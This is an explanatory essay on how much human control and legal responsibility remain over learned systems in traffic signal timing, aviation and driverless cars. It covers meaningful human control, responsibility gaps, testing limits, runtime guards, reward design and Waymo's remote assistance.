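# Learning systems in traffic control, diagnosis, flight and submarines: how much human control remains and who is liable

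## What it means for a person to control a machine

Machines help make many decisions on which lives depend. They time traffic signals, steer cars, read medical images, help fly aircraft and guide underwater vehicles. Engineers wrote every rule by hand for some of these machines, but others learned their behaviour from data. With trained machines, it is harder to say how much control people still have and who should answer for the harm when something goes wrong.

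An engineer in charge of the signals where a busy main road meets a side street could write a timing plan. On weekday mornings, the main road might get fifty seconds of green and the side street twenty, with fixed intervals between, so anyone with the plan could work out what each lamp will show at a quarter past eight. Another engineer, at a similar junction, could instead connect a program to the car detectors, let it decide when to switch the lights, and tell it to minimise the total time cars spend waiting.

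Suppose that interrupting the main road would delay forty cars by ten seconds each, a total of 400 car-seconds. Leaving one car on the side street for five minutes adds only 300, so a program that minimizes total waiting will leave it there. If the detectors count only cars, the total doesn't include pedestrians' waiting time. The second engineer did not choose either result. She could prevent both by setting a limit, such as that nobody waits longer than two minutes, but only if she foresaw the problem.

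### Automation, autonomy and learning

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure can, under certain conditions, harm people or the environment. It gives medical devices, nuclear power plants, cars and aircraft as examples, and a signalled junction also fits the definition. *Automation* (FAA, 2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device's independent performance of a function that a human formerly carried out. By this definition, the fixed timing plan is also automation, because it does what a police officer directing traffic once did.

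A system is more autonomous the more actions it selects and carries out without a person approving each one. A learning system gets its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error, rather than from handwritten rules. The second engineer would probably use reinforcement learning. In this method, the program tries an action, receives a numerical reward (here, more reward for less waiting) and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that actions that earned more reward become more likely.

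If training stops before the system goes into service, the model is frozen, and its parameters stay the same until the maker releases an update. Someone who tests a frozen model therefore knows that the public will get the same model that passed the test. If the system continues to learn, its parameters keep changing during use, which Ryan and colleagues list among the complications in working out who is responsible for what.

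Autonomy and learning can occur separately. An airbag deploys without anyone's approval, though none of its behaviour is learned. A model that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray for a radiologist may get all its behaviour from training and still take no action of its own.

### The parts of control

A person controls a machine to the extent that she can set its goal, know what it is doing, predict its behaviour well enough, and change or stop it in time. She can easily have some of these abilities without the others.

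The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, had working controls. But Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, report that the pilots did not know the aircraft had a new automatic control system, and did not manage to intervene when faulty sensors gave it false readings. According to Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the designers believed that the system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and the pilots were not trained to override it. The system followed handwritten rules, so people can lose control of a machine even when it does not learn.

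A person who knows how to control a machine may still not have time to do it. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers of automated vehicles needed between two and 26 seconds to take over. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 56 metres in two seconds and more than 700 in 26. The slower driver has a steering wheel, a brake and a legal duty to use them, but would take over too late in an emergency. Regulators may also allow cars without the controls a driver needs to intervene. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Transportation proposed ending the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automated driving.

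A lost chance to intervene matters more when nobody can undo the harm, as with a collision. Shneiderman points to the flash crashes in which high-frequency trading algorithms caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes. No trader could have reacted in time, but market managers can often repair the damage afterwards if they have good logs of the trades.

Foresight can sometimes compensate when people cannot intervene. Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers act too fast for humans to correct them, but people accept them because engineers have designed them carefully, tested them extensively and monitored them in use. Google Flu Trends, a service for predicting flu outbreaks, had the opposite problem. People had plenty of time to switch it off, but they failed to predict how it would behave. It did well at first, then deteriorated because its programmers had not anticipated changes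 in search algorithms and user behaviour.

Four questions put these abilities to work on a particular machine:

1. Who sets its goals and limits?
2. Who chooses each action?
3. Can a person stop a bad action in time?
4. Can anyone foresee how it will behave in new situations?

Knowing what the machine is doing is not listed separately because stopping the machine already requires it. A person who does not notice a bad action cannot interrupt it. The question of who chooses each action is included because, once a machine makes that choice, a person's control depends on the answers to the other three questions. Handing over the choice is not in itself a loss of control. At the first engineer's junction, a person has settled all the actions in advance. At the second, a person has set the goal and can switch the program off, but can foresee much less. The same questions apply to air traffic control,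 diagnosis, flight control and underwater vehicles, and the answers differ from field to field.

### Why a single scale misleads

Engineers have usually described these arrangements as a scale of levels. The best-known scale, from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, has ten. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 up, the computer acts first. It always informs the person afterward at level 7, does so only on request at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9, and ignores the person at level 10.

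This scale combines several different ones. The lower levels differ in who picks the option, level 6 introduces time, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. Level 6 covers both a veto period of half a minute and one of half a second. None of the levels concerns who set the goal or whether anyone can predict what the computer will do in a new situation. According to Shneiderman, Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

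The scale for cars has a different weakness as a measure of control, which is that it leaves out whether drivers are able to perform the role it assigns them. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE, runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). From Level 3 upward, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. The levels describe the role the design expects of the driver, whatever the driver does, which is a reasonable way to sort products. Someone who has stopped watching the road with adaptive cruise control switched on still has, in SAE's terms, the role of driver. The scale also leaves out automatic emergency braking because it intervenes only for a moment, although in that moment the car does something the driver did not choose.

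Shneiderman objects that both scales present a trade-off in which more automation always means less human control. He proposes two separate axes, so that a design can be high on both. A surgical robot, for example, automates a great deal and lets the surgeon make finer cuts than before. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates this as the key insight of his framework. The criticism is a little unfair to SAE, whose document makes a narrower claim about roles, but separating the axes is a clear improvement. However, a single axis for control does not capture how well people can foresee what a machine will do. Shneiderman has to place the airbag at "low human control", next to defensive weapons systems, because nobody can intervene in either, even though people can foresee what an airbag will do far better than what a weapon choosing among targets will do.

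### Meaningful human control

A more demanding account came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments widely agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one, meant to cover self-driving cars and other civilian machines as well. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on affects the outcome but has hardly any control over it.

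Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an ordinary action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They treat the machine as part of that process and arrive at two necessary conditions for human control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. It concerns what the system would do if things were different, as well as what it has done so far. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without error on new pictures, but most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. A system tracks wolves only if, across a wide variety of backgrounds, it would label a wolf as a wolf and would not label any other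 animal as one. This classifier would mislabel a husky in the snow, and no number of correct answers on similar pictures would have revealed that.

The reasons can be those of someone other than the person at the controls. An automated car should follow the traffic rules set by a public authority, even if its passenger has different views about speed limits. Changes to the machine's surroundings can also help it meet the condition. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still do so if planners give it a separate lane.

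The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects. This understanding may come before the harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink before driving. The condition fails when the two kinds of understanding are split between different people. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same split could easily arise between a software supplier and a city's traffic department.

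The main dispute is whether planning beforehand can replace a decision at the time. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others argue that a human must decide on each individual attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replies that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep control even if nobody is involved when the weapon fires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can control a machine from far away and in advance, but doubt that a procedure guarantees that the commander understands the machine. Their view seems right, and it also applies to any other machine that must act too fast, or too far away, for a person to correct it.

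They concede that someone must decide how reliable is reliable enough and whose reasons count, and these are moral and political choices that the theory cannot make. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds an ambiguity in the framework that must be resolved before designers can apply it. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions and is to blame for that reason.

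### Responsibility and liability

Suppose the driver on the side street gives up waiting after five minutes, goes through the red light and hits a cyclist. Ryan and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish four senses in which someone or something could be responsible. Role responsibility belongs to whoever had the job of setting a maximum wait. Causal responsibility falls on everything that helped cause the collision, including the driver and the program's timing. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and legal liability concerns whom the law can punish, restrain or order to pay.

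Blame and liability often do not go together. An employer may have to pay for what an employee did even if the employer contributed nothing to it, and some rules require people to pay when they did nothing wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tort liability (the duty to compensate for a civil wrong) and strict liability (a duty to pay without proof of fault) require only fairly simple causal control, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. This is too simple for the large part of tort law that rests on negligence. In negligence cases, as Ryan and colleagues explain, a court may use industry standards and expert evidence to judge whether the defendant took enough care in the situation, and a person who diligently followed good practice has a defence.

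An organisation can therefore assign responsibility to someone without giving that person any control. Ryan and colleagues describe the human operator as a potential "liability sink", who absorbs the blame for outputs the operator did not produce and may not understand. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, makes this problem worse. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) argues that road users who never had a fair opportunity to meet their obligations deserve less blame when an accident follows. There may then be nobody else who deserves the rest of the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 when writing about machines that learn from their surroundings and so become hard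 for anyone to predict.

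## How learning weakens the maker's control

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias argues that an operating manual passes control of a machine from the manufacturer to the operator, because it describes what the machine will do in normal use and so lets the buyer predict it. A manufacturer can write a manual only if she knows what the machine will do, and Matthias argues that the makers of learning systems no longer know. He concludes that nobody may be responsible for some of the harm these systems cause, but his technical claim could be right even if that conclusion is wrong.

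### From coder to creator

Matthias describes programmers losing control in steps, from "coder" to "creator of software organisms". A coder writes every instruction herself. She can inspect the program at any moment and explain it to someone who checks the explanation. Any error is hers, and she can find and fix it.

The programmer of an expert system writes facts and rules, such as which symptoms point to which fault in a motor. A separate program searches them for conclusions in an order she may not know, so she gives up control over the sequence of steps. Matthias does not think this matters much, because she can still read every rule and correct a bad one.

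With a neural network, the maker can no longer read what the system has learned or see what it has failed to learn. Training adjusts the strength of connections between simple units until the outputs match the examples, and the result is a large table of numbers. The maker has to present test inputs and draw conclusions from the outputs. However, the network can do tasks that she could not have written rules for, such as recognising distorted letters.

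Reinforcement learning, as Matthias describes it, also leaves the maker without a fixed system to test. The system explores and learns while it works, so it will have changed since any earlier test. It must sometimes try actions that turn out badly, so errors are part of the method. Even a mathematical proof that the system will eventually reach the best behaviour does not rule out errors along the way.

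In genetic programming, a computer generates many candidate programs, discards the poor ones and recombines the rest. The designer of a neural network still chooses its architecture and what its inputs and outputs mean, but Matthias thinks genetic programming removes even that control. The claim that this is a further loss is less convincing, since an evolved program consists of instructions that a patient engineer could read, however tangled they are.

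The maker of a mobile agent, such as a web crawler or a space vehicle, cannot observe it once it is in use and may learn of a fault too late to act. The same would be true of a vehicle with handwritten software.

Two of Matthias's cases show how the losses combine. In the first, a Mars rover stores a video image of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. One day it drives into a hole. The programmer can argue that the method was sensible and the code correct. The rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars, which was not in the program at launch.

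In the second case, a group of elevators in an office tower learns traffic patterns to reduce waiting, and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Matthias says the manufacturer could neither have predicted nor averted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since delivery. He is probably right that the manufacturer could not have predicted it, but wrong that it could not have prevented it. A system designed to minimise total waiting can leave one person waiting a long time whether or not it is still learning, as happened with the car on the side street. The manufacturer could have added a rule that no call waits longer than five minutes, without knowing what the elevators would learn. The rover is a harder case, because a rule against driving into holes does not help if the machine cannot recognise a hole.

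### Whether useful machines must keep learning

Matthias's argument also assumes that "practically useful technologies will have to learn during operation". He imagines sixteen elevators serving ninety floors, with a week-long conference on the 34th. Idle elevators should wait on that floor during the conference and stop doing so afterwards. He says only a system that learns in the building can manage this.

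But a frozen model could do this too. Its makers could give it the number of recent calls from each floor as an input and train it before delivery to send idle elevators to the busy floors. Its behaviour would change during the conference while its parameters stayed the same, and the makers could test it beforehand on invented patterns of calls.

Reinforcement learning does not have to take place in the environment where the system will be used either. *LeLaR* (2025) describes a satellite-pointing controller that engineers trained entirely in simulation and then ran in orbit on the small satellite InnoCube. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a review of the field, the controller came within one degree of its target on each axis in all seven trials, while the satellite's conventional controller did so in three of seven. Seven trials are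 little evidence of reliability over years of service, but one successful flight is enough to show that training and use can be separate.

The premise is partly right. Circumstances do change, and a model that never changes may get worse, as Google Flu Trends did. The maker can usually adapt the model by collecting data from its use, then training, testing and releasing a new version. Engineers on Earth could retrain the rover on its own pictures. But this takes time, and a machine may have to learn by itself if it must adjust within minutes to damage or strange surroundings while out of contact with people.

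Regulated products mostly use frozen models because regulators can assess each version before release. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls frozen models "learned" AI and systems that keep changing in service "learning" AI. A learning system has too many versions to assess, so its maker would have to show that the learning process itself is safe, whatever the system encounters. The FAA regards this as a research topic and mentions active monitoring and recurrent certification as possible answers.

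In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed rules that leave out systems that learn in service, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone website 120magl. The rules were not yet final in September 2026, when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency still had to respond to comments.

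### What stays unpredictable in a frozen model

A frozen model gives the same output every time it receives the same input, unless its makers build in randomness. This helps investigators after an accident, because they can replay the inputs and see the same mistake. But nobody can use this consistency to predict what the model will do with an untried input.

The classifier that confused snow with wolves could have made that mistake even if it had stopped learning after training. According to EASA, one of the main difficulties with learned components is showing that they will perform well enough on data that was not used to train them. After approval, a worn camera lens or a new kind of vehicle on the road can also make a model's inputs differ from its training data. EASA (2026) lists changes in operating context and data quality among the factors that learned systems may be sensitive to.

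The maker also has trouble saying why the model does what it does. In conventional engineering, a designer breaks down an aircraft's requirements into requirements for its systems and then their parts, and can trace each part back to its purpose. The FAA explains that learning breaks these links. A network may have thousands of weights, each used in simple arithmetic, and none of them corresponds to a requirement. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can usually work out which other cases it affects, but a network's wrong answer to one picture gives much less indication of which others it will get wrong. The FAA adds that engineers may not be able to identify a learned component's abnormal behaviour, which makes it hard to analyse the consequences.

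Updating a frozen network brings back some of the uncertainty that freezing removed. Retraining it to correct one mistake changes weights that also produce its correct answers, so the new version may fail where the old one worked. For this reason the FAA expects the maker to assure the safety of each version, which limits how often she can release one. A maker who discovers a fault may have to leave the faulty version in service while she tests the correction.

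### Why testing cannot simply restore control

A maker who cannot read the model cannot make up for this by testing every possible input, because there are too many. Even a picture of ten by ten pixels, each black or white, has 2^100 possible versions, more than a million trillion trillion, and a camera image has far more. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, note that no finite test set can certify a system across the whole of a large input space.

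She can instead run the system for a long time and estimate how often it fails. Suppose it has a probability p of failing in any one hour, whatever happened in the hours before. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−pn). To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, she needs a run so long that a system with a rate of p would get through it by luck at most 5% of the time:

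e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand hours takes 3,000 failure-free hours, which ten machines running day and night would complete in under two weeks. According to 120magl, "extremely improbable" in the EASA proposal means a rate below one in a billion flight hours. Showing that takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying without a break and 342 years for a thousand aircraft. One failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

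Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on assumptions that real tests rarely satisfy:

- **The system stays the same.** Strictly, the count starts again after every update, unless the maker can argue that the new version is at least as good as the old one. With continuing learning there is no single p to estimate.
- **The test conditions match those of use.** Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, define their test conditions as narrowly as one software version at junctions with traffic lights, in dry daylight, at 10 to 15 metres per second. They count a slightly different speed band as a separate set of conditions.
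- **One hour's result does not affect the next.** A car that misjudges a lorry in one instant is likely to misjudge it in the next, and Salako and Muhammad accept that independence is "only approximate, at best".
- **Someone recognises every failure.** When a safety monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not prove that the car needed to brake. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

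Poor records make the last problem worse. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that show when a monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

Assessors can accept fewer hours of testing if they already have good reasons to believe that a system is reliable. Salako and Muhammad use a statistical method that combines this prior confidence with operating data. For handwritten software, much of that confidence comes from inspecting the design. A learned component offers less to inspect, so it tends to need more test evidence where such evidence is hardest to get.

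Matthias dismisses statistics altogether, saying in a footnote that knowing 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors. This asks too much, since the maker of a brake cable cannot guarantee that a particular cable will hold either, and a well-supported failure rate still gives the maker useful foresight. For the most dangerous tasks, however, nobody can collect enough hours of data to support a low enough rate.

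### Guards, proofs and approved conditions

A maker who cannot predict everything a learned component will do may still be able to limit its behavior. A runtime guard is a simple, checkable mechanism that blocks or replaces the unsafe outputs of a more complex controller. *GURU* (2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. The complex controller runs the machine until the machine nears the edge of a region that engineers know to be safe. A decision module then switches to a simpler controller that they have verified. A guard could enforce the five-minute rule for elevators by having a simple dispatching program take over any call that has waited too long.

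Some guards correct single actions. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes one that uses a set of safe states and a backup controller proven never to take the system out of that set. At each step, the guard calculates the state that the learned controller's proposed action would lead to. If that state is in the set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup acts. A system that starts inside the set therefore stays there, whatever the learned controller proposes. This guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the machine moves, and the proof covers a neural network's approximation of that motion under the backup.

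Guards appeal to makers because they could retrain the learned component without repeating the whole safety argument, which would rest on the guard. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying guards does not meet the conditions for relying on them in this way. A guard can also fail together with the component it supervises. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a guard that receives the same corrupted camera data as the planner. A guard on the Mars rover that used the same video would miss the same hole, while one that measured tilt or the load on each wheel might not.

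Guards also reduce performance. A guard simple enough to verify may be too crude to tell a real danger from a harmless situation, and a car that keeps stopping for no reason is of little use. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of safety monitors "a major bottleneck". They let the monitor use the learned component's outputs, which designers normally forbid, and work out the conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds.

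Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a certain property for every input in a given range, can restore some of the maker's ability to foresee what the system will do. An early tool, Reluplex, proved ten properties of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. Christensen and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by checking networks against every entry in a table of correct advice for encounters between aircraft. The table, calculated from a model of such encounters, is too big for current onboard computers, so the researchers train the networks to reproduce it. They store the entries that the networks get wrong in a smaller table, which the system consults first.

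For horizontal manoeuvres, the networks got 99.65% of entries right on average. The networks and the table of exceptions together take up less than 5 mebibytes, while a version that uses only tables takes up at least 4 gibibytes, about 860 times as much. The combined system matches the original on every entry, but real encounters fall between entries, and the system rounds them to the nearest one. The demonstration also fixes the speed of both aircraft, and a full version would have to cover over a billion states in each part of the table. More importantly, the method needs a complete table of right answers to start from, and nobody has one for pictures of a street.

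A proof also cannot show that engineers proved the right thing. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that checking a system's steps does not supply a legitimate specification or establish that its assumptions about the environment are true. For example, elevators proven to minimise total waiting could still leave the executive on the 34th floor waiting too long.

Approved conditions, the places, weather or tasks for which a system has been cleared, reduce what the maker has to foresee. They also make the rule of three more believable, because tests can resemble use more closely when use is narrow. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out a process for specifying these conditions for the learned component itself. In its example, another collision-avoidance system, the process produced more detailed conditions than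 earlier descriptions of the same task. Someone or something must then notice when the machine has left those conditions. If makers give that job to another learned classifier, they have to show how often it fails, which again requires 3/p hours.

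## Road traffic: learned signal timing and driverless cars

A learned program may time traffic lights badly, but a separate device in the roadside cabinet stops it from giving two crossing streams of cars a green light at once. This device is one of the simplest runtime guards in everyday use. A driverless car has no guard that simple, so its maker relies more on approved operating conditions, remote staff and crash statistics.

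### Fixed plans, adaptive systems and learned signals

Engineers wrote the rules for most signals in use today, including many that respond to traffic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) divides signals into three groups. Fixed-time signals follow a timetable regardless of traffic. Actuated signals use detectors to extend a green light while cars keep coming, up to a limit. Adaptive signals keep recalculating their timings from measured traffic.

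The best-known adaptive signal systems use methods that people designed, rather than methods learned from data. SCOOT, which British government researchers developed in the 1970s, counts cars upstream of each junction, predicts the queues they will form and changes the signal timings by a few seconds at a time. SCATS, from Sydney, measures how fully traffic used the last green and adjusts the timings accordingly. With Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University, each junction calculates a schedule for the groups of cars approaching it and sends the expected departures to its neighbours. Its developers reported about 25% less travel time and 40% less waiting in a trial at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. Surtrac finds its schedules with a search method that people designed, so this result does not show how well learned systems perform.

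Reinforcement learning replaces the written method with trial and error. The program receives a description of the junction, called the state, which might consist of the queue on each road and which road has green. It then picks an action, such as keeping the lights as they are or switching them, and receives a reward. In a common version, Q-learning, the program stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This number estimates the total reward that will follow from taking that action and choosing as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. After each action the program corrects its estimate:

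Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount γ sets how much future rewards count.

Take a junction with two phases, green for the main road or green for the side street, and a decision every ten seconds. The reward is minus the number of car-seconds of waiting in those ten seconds. The main road has green and no queue, and three cars are waiting on the side street. The program's estimates so far are −60 for keeping the main road green and −50 for switching, so it switches. The three cars wait another four seconds each while the lights change. Four cars arrive on the main road and wait five seconds each on average. The total is 12 + 20 = 32 car-seconds, so the reward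 is −32. Suppose the best estimate in the new state is −40. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate for switching is

−50 + 0.1 × [−32 + 0.9 × (−40) − (−50)] = −50 + 0.1 × (−18) = −51.8.

Switching went worse than expected, so its estimate drops a little but stays above −60, and the program would switch again. If the same thing happened every time and the other estimates stayed the same, the eighth update would take the estimate for switching below −60. The program would then start leaving the three cars to wait, even though nobody wrote a rule in favour of the main road.

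A real junction has too many states to list the value of each one in a table. Twenty possible queue lengths on each of four approaches, combined with four signal phases, make 640,000 states, so designers usually train a neural network to estimate the values. The network also produces estimates for states that never came up in training, and nobody has checked those estimates. Researchers normally train the network in a simulator because some of the actions it tries turn out badly.

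### How the reward decides who waits

The reward in this example leaves out pedestrians. Over the ten seconds alone, keeping the main road green causes 30 car-seconds of waiting and switching causes 32, so keeping it green is slightly better. Two people waiting to cross the main road, who can do so while the side street has green, would change the result. If a second of their time counts as much as a driver's, keeping the main road green causes 50 seconds of waiting and switching causes 40, so switching is better.

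The program must also be able to detect pedestrians. A push button registers that somebody wants to cross, but not whether it is one person or a school class.

Engineers also choose whether to count one long wait as worse than many short ones. An engineer who wanted to protect the car left on the side street could square each wait before adding them up. Delaying forty cars by ten seconds would then add 40 × 10² = 4,000 to the total, while leaving one car for five minutes would add 300² = 90,000, so the program would learn to let the car go much sooner.

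Other goals favour different road users. A reward based on the number of vehicles that get through counts a full bus the same as a car with one person in it. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) aims at low emissions, a goal that penalises stopping a heavy lorry but not making a pedestrian wait, unless the designer adds a separate term. A city council could easily buy a program that gives no weight to pedestrians' time, even if it would never vote for that as a policy.

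### From the simulator to the street

Learned signal control has performed very well in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46.3% less delay than a fixed-time plan and 34.4% less than actuated control, averaged over five simulated runs with medium traffic. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. *Evaluating the Robustness* criticises researchers for often comparing learned control with fixed-time plans when cities mostly use adaptive ones.

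Simulated traffic is also simpler than real traffic, where detectors fail, lorries unload in the bus lane and drivers block the junction. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) identifies two unsolved problems for use on real roads: making controllers cope with traffic demand unlike any in their training, and adapting them to new networks without training them from scratch. Researchers have started to build standard tests, such as *Sim2Signal* (2026), for moving controllers from simulators to real roads.

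The clearest test of reinforcement learning on real roads set speed limits rather than signal timings. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained in a simulator and then put in charge of 67 variable speed limit controllers on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. It started in March 2024 and made about 35 million decisions in six months, or roughly one every 30 seconds for each controller, which is too many for traffic engineers to approve one by one. The system was 14% more accurate at warning drivers of slow traffic ahead and responded to unexpected congestion with 75% less delay. Preliminary data also show a 26% lower crash rate and half as many secondary crashes (those that follow from an earlier one). The crash figures are weaker evidence than the warning figures, because six months is a short time to count crashes on one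 road, and weather or roadworks can also affect the number of crashes.

The results for Hangzhou's City Brain are harder to interpret. Alibaba and the city launched the system in 2016 to adjust signals using traffic cameras and other data. Alibaba later said that traffic was moving about 15% faster in Xiaoshan district, where City Brain controlled around a hundred junctions. This before-and-after figure comes from the vendor and does not separate the effect of learned components from that of better cameras or ordinary retiming. Hangzhou also appears in many papers on reinforcement learning, but usually as a simulated network of sixteen junctions based on the city's data.

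Google's Green Light suggests changes to signal timing, and the city's engineers decide whether to apply them. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* explains that Google's models infer a junction's current signal sequence from anonymised phone movements and look for changes that would reduce delay. Most suggestions are small, such as moving a few seconds from one phase to another or adjusting the offset between two neighbouring signals. If engineers apply a change, Google reports on its effects within a few weeks. Boston has applied suggestions at more than a quarter of its about 900 signalised junctions since 2024.

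The City of Boston measured 21% less delay and 33% fewer unnecessary stops at one junction in the North End, and 24% less delay and 34% fewer stops at another in Charlestown. These results come from real streets, but the city describes the Charlestown junction as one of its best, so the average effect is probably smaller. Google Research's *Green Light* gives a potential reduction in stops of "up to 30%", which is also a best case.

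Engineers can stay in control of Green Light because its suggestions aren't urgent. An engineer can spend a week checking a suggestion, and can reverse the change if conditions on the street get worse. She also has a reason to check, since Google's models base their suggestions on driving data. If a suggestion takes away a few seconds that an elderly person needs to cross, she may be the only one who notices.

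### The monitor that forbids conflicting greens

Separate hardware can override a signal controller, whether learned or not. In North America, this is a unit called a conflict monitor, or malfunction management unit, which measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps. A technician sets it up with a list of which movements may have green together. If it detects voltage for more than about half a second on two greens that are not listed together, it disconnects the controller and sets the junction to flashing. The lights keep flashing until a technician has found the fault.

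The monitor is an effective safeguard because it is simple. It measures the wires to the lamps directly, so it can catch a controller's error without identifying the cause, and false data from a detector cannot affect its readings. The controller also enforces minimum green times, yellow times and the time pedestrians need to finish crossing, and a learned program can only request changes within those limits.

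These safeguards do not protect a driver on a side street or a pedestrian from a four-minute wait, because a signal plan can be unfair without giving conflicting greens. Someone has to set a separate limit on waiting times or check the data for long waits.

The flashing lights also depend on drivers to treat the junction as a stop and work out who goes first, and more and more cars have no driver.

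### What a driverless car learns

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis that are Level 4 on SAE's scale, meaning they do all the driving without supervision under certain conditions. Unlike the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, a Waymo taxi has no supervising driver, and its passengers have no driving task.

A driverless car's software has to detect what is around the car, predict how it will move, plan a path and turn the plan into steering and braking. Neural networks do most of the detecting, because nobody can write rules that pick out a child between parked cars from camera and laser data. They also do much of the predicting, after training on recordings of how people and vehicles moved. Planning combines learned parts with written rules and checks, in proportions that vary between makers and are mostly undisclosed. Steering along the chosen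 path mostly uses conventional control engineering. Tesla has gone furthest in training a single network to turn camera images into driving commands.

The learned parts are frozen, and Waymo alters the behaviour of its fleet by releasing software updates.

### What remote staff can do

Waymo's remote assistants help its cars but don't drive them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends them a question when its software is uncertain, and the software can use or reject the answer. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

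Remote assistants cannot prevent a collision by answering a car's questions. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds each way from American centres and 250 from those abroad. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about seven metres during a half-second round trip, before anyone has read the question. Assistants can still help after a collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, reports that a remote assistant then called the emergency number and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

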